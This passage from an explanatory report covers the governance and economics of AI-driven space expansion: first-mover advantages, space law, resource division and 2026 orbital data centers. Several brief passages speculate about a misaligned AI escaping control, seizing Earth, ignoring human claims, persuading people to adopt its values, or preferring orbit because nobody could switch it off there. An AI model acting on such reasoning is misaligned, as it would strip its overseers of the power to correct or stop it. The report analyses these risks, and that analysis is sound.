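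As a remedy, it proposes putting an AI guard on every departing probe. The guard would stay stronger than anyone in the new colony, watch the colony's heavy industry, prevent a short list of very serious harms, and let no further probe leave without a copy of the guard aboard. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. The guard would supply the government that Torres thought impossible, because it would travel with the settlers instead of ruling from far away.

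It would also be a permanent police force that nobody could overthrow. Forethought admits that the wrong rules might last forever and that a single bug could affect every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards could enforce only the narrow code. A believer in Deudney's argument could add that the scheme has to work in every star system for as long as colonies can harm one another, and that staying out of space is the easiest way to avoid needing it.

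### Thinking before leaving

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill propose steps to take before deciding whether expansion is worthwhile. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity first bring the risk of catastrophe down and keep it low, then spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is worth having, and only then make changes it cannot undo. MacAskill defends a similar "long reflection". On this view, an AI that offered to settle the galaxy tomorrow would be doing harm even if it were sincere, because it would fix the values of the future before anyone had examined them.

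By Ord's figures, little is lost by waiting, but it is harder to decide who should do the thinking in the meantime. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, AIs running at thousands of times human speed reflect on the meaning of existence and shape the values that spread into space. According to a comment on *AI 2040*, its plan for governing space accepts that advanced AI might have to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. Some help of that kind may be unavoidable. But if people simply accept the AI's answers, they haven't done the reflecting themselves, and they can't tell whether the AI has found the right values or persuaded them to adopt its own.

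Someone also has to keep everyone from leaving early. That would be easy at present, because launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes that use fusion to stop would take about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or a year and a half of humanity's energy supply. The satellite rings in the race ending could supply that in under a tenth of a second, so a ban on departures would have to be in force before industry in space grew large. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill gives another reason to act early: a country or company with a brief technological lead could make its lead permanent by grabbing the solar system's unowned resources.

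## Economic models and space law: who would own the solar system

A brief lead could become permanent even if AI remains obedient. One government or company might order a superintelligence to industrialize space before anyone else could, leaving everyone else at the mercy of whoever gave the order. How likely this is depends on how much advantage a short head start provides and whether any law would prevent it.

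### What a year's head start is worth

Suppose two countries build the same self-replicating industry in space, with a doubling time of d years, and one starts a year before the other. As long as both keep growing at that rate, the leader is ahead by a constant factor of

2^(1/d).

The last column of the table assumes that both keep growing until they have used up the Sun's output, and that neither takes anything from the other.

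| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to the other country | Leader's final share of the sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 1.12 times | 53 percent |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67 percent |
| 7.5 months (about the average in Armstrong and Sandberg's model) | 3 times | 75 percent |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98 percent |
| 1 week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times | practically all |

This lasting lead is called a first-mover advantage. If the head start is one year and industry doubles every year, the advantage is modest, and the slower country still gets a third of the Sun's energy. If industry doubles every month, the slower country gets about one part in 4,000. That is still about 5 billion times humanity's present energy supply, but the faster country could crush it at any time. Only the ratio of the head start to the doubling time matters, so a one-month lead with monthly doubling gives the same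 advantage as a one-year lead with yearly doubling.

Growth might also speed up as it goes, because AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Tom Davidson uses a simple equation for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite on a definite date, which no real economy can manage, but the curve may be a fair description of the years before growth runs into physical limits.

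If a second country follows the same curve a year behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 1/τ, where τ is the number of years left before the leader's curve reaches infinity. The factor is 1.1 ten years before that date, 2 one year before, and 13 one month before. In practice, growth would stop accelerating at some fastest doubling time. Once both countries had reached it, the gap between them would be the one in the table for that doubling time.

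A country can also pull ahead by growing faster from the start. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one that grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have increased by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about 9.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. In his equation, an economy's growth rate rises with its size. A country that starts with 60 percent of world output produces 1.5 times as much as everyone else combined. By the time it has grown tenfold, it produces 6 times as much, and after growing a hundredfold, about 50 times as much.

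To outgrow the rest of the world, a country has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about 25 percent, and if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

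No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade, in computer chips for example, would hurt everyone. But if this cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a few weeks of lost growth might seem minor in an economy that doubled every few weeks.

Davidson is much less sure that a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. Countries that are behind can adopt technology without having to invent it, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. A leader could try to guard its inventions, but customers can take a robot apart, and rivals can train their own AI on the output of any AI they can rent. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so self-replicating robots designed by American AI might be built by German workers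 in German factories. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely candidates are a bloc of allies shutting out authoritarian countries and a small group that has seized power in a coup.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI does all the research, no human employee would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could get a job there. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good point about research secrets, but customers could still take robots apart and copy them.

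The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology or a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway.

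Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could come to own more productive capital than the rest of the world. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of robots and factories, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches people, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the faster case was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company's AI might already be well beyond human level.

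In this argument, space could either preserve a country's lead or enlarge it. Technology must eventually reach its limits, and when the leader stops growing, the others catch up. But a country that held 90 percent of world output for only a few years could use that time to claim 90 percent of the solar system, leaving the others without the resources to catch up. Space would enlarge a lead if a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether it could.

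### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, describes three occasions on which someone might gain control of humanity's long-term future. The first is a contest for the Earth, which the best AI or the best self-replicating machines would win. If nobody wins it, the next contest is for the Sun, and after that for the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first contest has about a 70 percent chance of deciding who gains control and the second about 30 percent, which leaves almost no chance for the third.

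He gives the galaxy so little weight because the Sun's owner could decide who leaves. A group that set out for Alpha Centauri without first securing the Sun would have no swarm to launch its ship. If it relied on lasers instead, both to push the ship and to slow it down, a rival that came to dominate the solar system could block the beam, and the ship would fly past its destination.

Stone expects builders to use asteroids rather than Mercury, and estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. When a reader asked where those limits came from, he called them the subjective opinion of someone who has spent a good deal of time on the question. They rest mostly on his unpublished variations on Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury timetable. In a contest, though, building a small part of the swarm matters more than finishing it. A thousandth of the swarm would supply about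 20 billion times the energy humanity uses now, and would need only ten more doublings to be complete.

In Stone's model, a first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years, and about 150 times after five. A rival that noticed after four years would have to launch 80 times as much hardware as the leader first launched to match it. If the leader had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and it might not be able to build and launch that much before the leader had grown further.

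If the leader's industry grows 80-fold in four years, a rival starting four years late would have to start 80 times as large as the leader did to draw level immediately. A rival could also start as small as the leader did and overtake it later, but only if its machines were much better. The leader's industry doubles about every 7.6 months and would need about 35 years to build a full swarm. A rival that started four years late and doubled its industry every six months would catch up 19 years after the leader began. If the rival's industry doubled every seven months, it would not catch up until after the leader had finished the swarm.

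Builders could also block each other's light. Collectors closer to the Sun shade everything behind them, so Stone expects each side to move inward until its equipment melts or can no longer get rid of its heat. A closed swarm at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 1,250 K, far too hot for ordinary solar cells. He sees shading as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun peacefully. It is also a reason to doubt that the first mover would win, because a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could shade the first mover's entire swarm.

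### Replies to Stone

Davidson replied that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone built much in space. Waste heat limits how far an economy can grow on Earth, but probably not soon enough to change his conclusion. Energy use can double about nine times before it warms the planet by 6 K. By Davidson's equation, if output grew in step with energy use and nobody copied anything, nine doublings would take a country from 60 percent of world output to more than 99 percent. With a lot of copying, the countries might still be close in output when they reached the heat limit, in which case the contest would move to space.

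Another reader objected that no serious rival would give anyone a year's start. If self-replicating industry works in space, it also works on Earth, and every country that had it would be racing to use it. In the reader's view, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone answered that a weaker country might make an unusually large bet on space while the others competed on the ground. He also thinks a builder could disguise its swarm as an asteroid mine, since thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on. But he gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and doesn't expect it to work for long.

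A third reader pointed out that the technology does not exist. Few people work on the separate parts, such as space mining and beamed power, and they have little funding. The reader said their work is about as far from a self-running factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. A research program larger than Apollo might close that gap quickly, but nobody could keep it secret. This is a strong objection to the idea that people could secretly build a swarm in the next decade or two. It is weaker if a superintelligence does the building, though even a superintelligence would need years of visible testing.

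A leader might not need to outgrow its rivals if it could keep them on the ground. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) introduces a discussion between Davidson and Avi Parrack about whether the United States could use its lead in launch to "pull up the ladder". Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, and Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it. Filling Earth's orbit with debris looks like a poor way to keep rivals on the ground. In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, the investigator says they had expected deliberate debris to matter a great deal but found that it matters much less, although there could be better ways to block launches.

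### What the law forbids and leaves open

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It makes space free for every country to explore and use, and it forbids "national appropriation" of space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Countries must authorize and supervise what their companies do there. A country can leave the treaty on one year's notice.

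The treaty does not settle whether a company may own what it digs up. Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Existing practice supports this view. The United States kept the rocks its astronauts brought back from the Moon, and Japan and the United States have since brought back asteroid material with little objection. But the comparison was made with small amounts in mind. On this reading, a company that took Mercury apart would own all the rock, leaving no planet for anyone to claim.

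The legal status of sunlight is even less certain. Every spacecraft with solar panels uses it, including NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which orbits the Sun. Stone concludes that building a Dyson swarm is legal at present. A lawyer could argue that a swarm which left no light for anyone else would be appropriation "by means of use", which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Nobody has had to decide the question, and the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that the treaty has no mechanism for settling disputes.

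Countries tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which calls the solar system's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its members to setting up an international system for managing them once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain from an asteroid or elsewhere in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, and more than 50 countries have now joined. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.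 They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others are expected to coordinate with that country before acting. A safety zone around a single lunar base would be harmless, but zones around a thousand asteroid mines could give a country something close to ownership of the asteroids.

China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. According to ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law*, the United States and China both first tried to set rules through the United Nations. When that failed, the United States made agreements with partners outside the UN, while China turned to joint projects such as the International Lunar Research Station. Freeman (2025) found that China now accepts the idea of space as a global commons, which it used to reject. The United States officially rejected the idea in 2020.

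A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting non-binding principles for the use of space resources, under a plan that runs to 2027. Its talks concern mining that companies hope to do in the next few decades, such as extracting water from the Moon. William MacAskill thinks the people who could negotiate rules for very rapid expansion do not discuss it seriously, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

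### Buying time

Without new rules, MacAskill expects "seizers keepers", in which whoever reaches a resource first holds it indefinitely. In *How to make the future better* he proposes limiting how much anyone may take, or requiring many countries to approve each claim. The limits could take effect only once a set condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries that doubt this will ever happen would expect to give up nothing by agreeing.

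That trigger would leave little time for further talks. An industry at 1 percent of the Earth's economy needs fewer than seven doublings to equal it. That takes more than six years if the industry doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Countries would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens after the trigger and who carries out inspections.

MacAskill also wants new institutions to be explicitly temporary, lapsing unless their members renew them. His model, which he also describes in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, is Intelsat, the American-led international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took another four years to come into force. Knowing that the first terms would not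 last helped persuade other countries to join.

Temporary agreements work better for bans than for permissions. If a 20-year ban on large claims lapses, the resources are still there and countries can decide again. If countries let everyone take what they like for 20 years, an industry that doubled every year could grow a millionfold, and its owner would not need to renegotiate. Even a ban might lapse at a bad moment, which is perhaps why MacAskill suggests that some terms could expire after a certain amount of computing rather than a number of years.

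He also suggests that future space laws forbid anyone to travel beyond the solar system, or claim anything there, without international agreement. There could be an exception for missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance because it would affect few people's plans. But if Stone is right that the owner of the Sun decides who leaves the solar system, the clause would come too late unless other rules had already stopped anyone from taking the Sun.

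### Dividing the resources

The Sun produces enough energy for a generous division. Its output, split equally among eight billion people, would give each person 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,500 times what all of humanity uses now. If the leading country kept 99 percent and divided the rest equally, each person would still have 25 times what humanity uses now.

MacAskill uses this abundance to argue that leaders should promise to share. He writes that a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous prize is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it and a 20 percent chance of nothing. This is true for people with ordinary wants, who would hardly notice the missing fifth, but someone who values every additional star as much as the last would consider the two options equally good.

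An equal division also requires deciding who gets a share. MacAskill asks about future generations, digital people, and people who don't want to own a distant star. If every digital person got a share, whoever made the most copies of themselves would get the most. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raised this problem, and the essay's author suggested counting all the copies as one person.

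The essay criticizes the epilogue to *AI 2040*, in which people receive claims to space and may sell them. It compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The essay argues that the stakes would be higher in space because the length of a life run on computers depends on the energy available, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

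A commenter on *AI 2040: Plan A* doubted that most people could sell their claims, because there would not be enough money on Earth to buy them all. But a glut usually lowers prices rather than stopping sales, and in Russia low prices let a few buyers take over.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* offers two remedies. One is to forbid people to sell, pledge or lease their shares, as American law forbids people to sign away their Social Security benefits. The other is to divide only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and decide about each more distant shell later, so that people can correct early mistakes. The ban on sales would also prevent trades that help both sides. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the classic case for markets and democracy mostly holds in the far future too, which is some reason to let people trade. Letting people sell all but enough of their share for a long life would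 keep most of the benefits of both the ban and trade.

Shared ownership might work better than individual shares. Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* compares two existing systems. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates countries' claims to radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and the philosopher James Schwartz has proposed mining rights for states on that model. Ternier tends to prefer the rules for deep-seabed mining, under which an international authority issues licenses and companies from rich countries must set aside part of the area they explore for the authority and developing countries. The seabed rules do more to prevent "seizers keepers", but the United States never joined the treaty that established them, and a system for space would fail if the leading space power stayed out.

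How the resources are divided is a separate question from how people use them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that a nearly ideal future may depend on decision-makers who are unsure what is right and want to find out. An equal division does not guarantee such decision-makers, and giving each government a share could leave a dictator in charge of a vast number of future people. *AI 2040* proposes banning slavery and torture everywhere. Its supplement on space suggests sending an AI guard with every probe to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, and Forethought took the idea for its own guards from that supplement. Such guards could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems.

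### Law against a misaligned AI

All of these proposals assume that whoever holds power will respect a claim on paper. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to. AIs might work out a system of property among themselves, but it would not include people, just as human property law does not recognize the marks that dogs leave on trees. The essay adds that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. Investors who expect their shares in an AI company to make them owners of galaxies could therefore be disappointed under either kind of AI.

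Barnett argues that AIs might do better by trading than by stealing, which would make law matter a little more. This argument applies while there are many AIs of similar strength that need each other to keep their promises. Human claims might survive in such a world if the AIs could not ignore them without weakening their own claims. An AI with sole control of the Sun's energy could ignore human claims without that risk.

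Law can do more before an AI reaches that position, while it still depends on people for factories, launches and permits. Because the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, a government could refuse to license self-replicating machinery that people cannot shut down. It could also require developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, as MacAskill suggests, although the effect would depend on how well the training works.

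Limits on space industry would also slow a misaligned AI that escaped human control, because it would have less industry to take over. If space industry were a thousandth of the size it would otherwise have reached, the AI would need about ten more doublings to make up the difference. That would take ten years if industry doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every month.

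## Observation of industry: AI computing in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run on their own solar panels. According to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX's application described the plan as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole energy output of its star. People chose this project and several smaller ones without a superintelligence prompting them, so it is possible to observe whether demand for computing leads industry to capture more of the Sun's energy.

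### SpaceX's plan

SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink internet satellites, applied to the FCC in January 2026. In February it bought xAI, the AI company of its chief executive, Elon Musk, so it now trains AI models as well as building and launching satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that cheap computing in orbit probably depends on this one company, which adds to the worry about concentrated power.

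New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each Starmind satellite is 70 to 75 meters across, produces up to 250 kilowatts and orbits at an altitude between 500 and 1,002 km. On December 1 the chipmaker Nvidia presented the computer the satellites will carry, which links 72 of its AI chips. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first satellite in 2027, although SpaceX said in its filing to go public that deployment would begin "as early as 2028".

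The reported design has 110 square meters of radiators that give off heat from both faces. At 60 °C, near the highest coolant temperature that Forethought considers practical, they would shed about 140 kilowatts. To shed 250 kilowatts, they would have to be at about 110 °C, but AI chips slow themselves down at around 85 °C. The satellites will probably run well below their peak power, unless the radiators turn out to be larger or SpaceX uses heat pumps to make them hotter.

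The FCC's approval is limited to backup radio links, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, and SpaceX must submit more documents on debris before it uses some of the orbits above 600 km. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are working today.

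Amazon, which has a rival satellite business, had asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan, calling it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX itself warned investors that the technologies were "unproven" and might never be profitable, Ziady reports in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*. Astronomers objected that the satellites would be extremely bright and that their radio emissions and waste heat would threaten sensitive instruments.

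### What is already running

SpaceX had not launched a Starmind satellite by early December 2026, but others had put small AI computers in orbit.

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, the first data-center AI chip in space. Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) reports that the satellite trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites, and its CEO, Philip Johnston, expects them to compete with data centers on the ground from mid-2028. The second satellite was due in October 2026, but The Vanguard USA's *China's orbital data centers and NASA chief's AI race pitch* now puts it in 2027. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, values the company at $2.3 billion, about twice its value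 in March, but warns that launches will be hard to book once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

Google calls Project Suncatcher a research program. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026), the project's leader, Travis Beals, confirmed the launch of its first satellite on October 1. He says that Google built it with the satellite company Planet and that it flew on a SpaceX rocket. It carries four of Google's AI chips. They can run for only 15 minutes at a time before heat becomes a problem, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links, and eventually to fly clusters of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer.

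China has more AI satellites in orbit. The research institute Zhejiang Lab and its partners launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. By February 2026 the partners had run ten AI models on them, according to Xinhua's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026), and they plan more than 1,000 satellites. ADA Space, a company that worked on the first 12, plans a larger constellation of its own, with 1,000 satellites by 2030 and 2,800 by 2035, according to Xinhua's *From ground to orbit*.

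ADA Space launched eight more satellites on October 14, 2026. In November the company announced that one of them had trained a model with 32 billion parameters for 45 minutes without a break (Adaspace, 2026). That is a real advance on Starcloud's Shakespeare model, though training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The satellite's cooling system can handle a computer of about 10 kilowatts. Reaching the 100 gigawatts that SpaceX and Forethought have in mind for the 2030s would take 23 doublings.

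### Whether orbit is cheaper

Forethought's model compares the cost of computing on the ground and in orbit, starting with sunlight. In the right orbit a panel is in full sun about 95 percent of the time, at 1,361 watts per square meter. A panel at a good desert site averages about 30 percent of its rated output, and the rating assumes 1,000 watts per square meter. The ratio is

(0.95 × 1,361) / (0.30 × 1,000) ≈ 4.3,

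which is in the middle of Forethought's range of three to five. Google and Starcloud both put the advantage at about eight, which would be right only in comparison with a cloudier site.

When Forethought published the model in May 2026, putting a kilogram in orbit cost about $1,500. The table gives Forethought's estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years, which is how long it expects the satellites to last.

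| Where the computers are | Cost over five years |
| --- | --- |
| On the ground, with grid power | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbit therefore becomes competitive at around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the 2026 price. But every total in the table includes $25.6 billion for computers, which cost the same everywhere, so at $100 per kilogram a company that moved from the grid to orbit would save only about 7 percent. Sunlight is much better in space than on the ground, but energy is a small part of the total cost, which limits the savings.

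Forethought estimates that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, less than data centers on the ground spend on it, although many consider cooling the idea's fatal flaw because a vacuum carries no heat away. The estimate assumes radiators that shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, and nobody has flown such radiators at this scale. With radiators like the station's, a gigawatt of capacity would cost $3.5 billion more at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, which would cancel the saving.

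Repairs are a bigger problem, because technicians can replace a dead chip on the ground but not in orbit, where its share of the panels and radiators goes to waste. Based on failures in a large cluster run by Meta, Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, which leaves 62 percent after five years (0.91⁵). Its model accounts for this loss by adding 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The true failure rate in orbit could be lower or much higher, and three small satellite programs have not run long enough to show which.

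Satellites also exchange data slowly. Current laser links carry up to about 100 gigabits per second, far less than the data rate needed between the thousands of chips that train a leading model. Forethought expects that, at least at first, orbital data centers will answer users' requests while training stays on the ground.

### Whether the launches will come

The forecast of $100 per kilogram depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought assumes that its lower stage costs $60 million to build and its upper stage $30 million. If each stage flies ten times, each flight uses up $9 million of hardware. Fuel and servicing add $5 million, so a payload of 150 tons costs about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX threw away both stages after every flight, the cost would be about $475 per kilogram.

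By that standard, the flight of November 13, 2026 was important because SpaceX recovered an upper stage for the first time. The stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled Earth 14 times and returned to the launch tower, which caught it in its mechanical arms. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the company lost the lower stage on the same flight after a low-fuel alarm, and that one catch does not establish routine reuse. SpaceX has not yet flown any upper stage twice. TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) gives December 16 as the earliest date for the next flight, but SpaceX has not confirmed that date and the flight could slip into 2027.

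Forethought describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030 and makes 1,095 flights in 2031, which put about 4 gigawatts in orbit. In the fast one, Starship makes more than 10,000 flights in 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Musk's target is 30 flights a day by 2030.

People with a stake in the technology are less hopeful. Beals told reporters that he did not expect computing in orbit to be cheaper within five years. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google thinks it could become feasible around 2035 if launch falls to about $200 per kilogram. Google thus allows several more years than Forethought to reach a higher launch price. Even Forethought's slow scenario looks optimistic compared with SpaceX's record of 165 orbital flights in a year, all on the much smaller Falcon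 9. When Forethought wrote, American regulators had approved at most 145 Starship flights a year.

The next table shows how many Starmind satellites each rate could support, assuming that a satellite weighs 4 tons, Starship carries 150 tons, and SpaceX replaces each satellite after five years. KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) reports that an environmental group gave the FCC the 4-ton figure.

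| Starship flights a year | Satellites the flights could sustain | Peak power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 145 (approved by May 2026) | 27,000 | 7 GW |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slow scenario) | 205,000 | 51 GW |
| 5,300 | 1 million | 250 GW |
| 10,950 (Musk's target) | 2 million | 510 GW |

SpaceX would need more than 500 flights a year to sustain the 100,000 satellites that its license requires by 2035, which is more than the approved launch rate allows. A higher limit may meet resistance over rocket exhaust. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that putting a ton into orbit takes 10 to 30 tons of fuel, much of which ends up as exhaust in the upper atmosphere.

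Even if launches cost SpaceX little, other companies may still pay high prices. Until a rival has a comparable rocket, which Forethought thinks is several years away, SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost and charge Starcloud as much as Starcloud is willing to pay.

### Why companies want to leave the ground

If orbit would save so little, the main attraction may be speed. In many parts of the United States, a new data center waits up to five years for a connection to the grid, and local opposition had blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals with two federal agencies and has no neighbors who might object.

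SpaceX is still building on the ground, however. It plans a gas-powered data center in Texas with an initial cost of about $24 billion. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy* reports that the permit application lists about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells. Matching that capacity in orbit would take about 17,000 Starmind satellites, roughly the total number of satellites now working.

This is evidence that demand for AI computing can lead industry to use sunlight in space, because companies are spending their own money on it. In earlier arguments for a Dyson swarm, that step was only an assumption. But the demand could fade, and Forethought expects the supply of chips to become a tighter limit than the supply of rockets. Growth in orbit would also slow if governments made it easier to build on the ground.

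The industry's move to orbit is weaker evidence about what an AI would choose. Companies are going there partly to avoid permits, queues and protests, which would not constrain an AI that had taken control of Earth. Such an AI might fill the deserts with solar panels first and leave only when waste heat began to limit it. An AI that did not control Earth might find orbit attractive because nobody could walk in and switch it off. But anti-satellite weapons could destroy its computers, and without replacements from Earth it would lose more than 90 percent of its computing within 26 years, even if the satellites stayed in orbit that long. Nothing now in orbit can make spare parts or copy itself.

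### From a million satellites to a millionth of the Sun

Musk's stated aim goes far beyond Starmind. He has spoken of using a millionth of the Sun's output for AI. When announcing the purchase of xAI, he proposed making satellites in factories on the Moon and launching them into deep space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher. He thought this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year.

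A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. If n is the number of doublings needed to get there from 100 gigawatts, then

n = log₂(3.8 × 10²⁰ / 10¹¹) ≈ 32.

Reaching the Sun's whole output takes about 52 doublings. These figures count only the satellites' electricity as their share of that output. Their panels convert perhaps a fifth of the light they intercept, so counting all of that light would reduce each figure by about two doublings.

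SpaceX raised its number of launches from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling every 1.8 years. At that pace, 32 doublings would take nearly 60 years and 52 would take about 95. But the pace could not last that long with satellites launched from Earth into low orbits, for two reasons.

One limit on growth is the room available around Earth. Seen from the Sun, the altitudes that Starmind will use form a thin ring around the planet. Panels filling that ring would produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, only 16 doublings above 100 gigawatts, and collisions would presumably stop the growth much earlier. Capturing a millionth of the Sun's output would require putting most of the collectors in orbit around the Sun.

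The other is weight. Satellites like Starmind's would need a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg to intercept a millionth of the Sun's light. Launching that much from Earth at 30 Starship flights a day would take more than 700 million years. But it is only 1/60,000 of the Moon's mass, which is why Musk wants factories there. Intercepting all the sunlight would take satellites with nearly four times the mass of Mercury, so a full swarm would need far lighter collectors, like the thin mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design.

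At a steady rate of 1,000 terawatts a year, even Musk's lunar factories would need 380,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output, and if the satellites lasted five years, the total would level off at 5,000 terawatts. To go further, the factories would have to build more factories, and the missing few percent that Marinko describes, such as chips and bearings, would then limit how fast they could grow. Data centers in orbit might pay for research on that problem, but so far building them has not required solving any of it.

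Musk describes two different roles for people in this future. The same statement said that orbital data centers would pay for bases on the Moon and a civilization on Mars. But in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he doubted that people could stay in charge once they made up only a small part of all intelligence. He hoped to give AI values that would lead it to spread intelligence through the universe and to find humanity interesting enough to keep. If he is right about control, people would be disempowered even if his hopes came true, and their lives would depend on AI having values that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

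### Whether settlers could use the same machines

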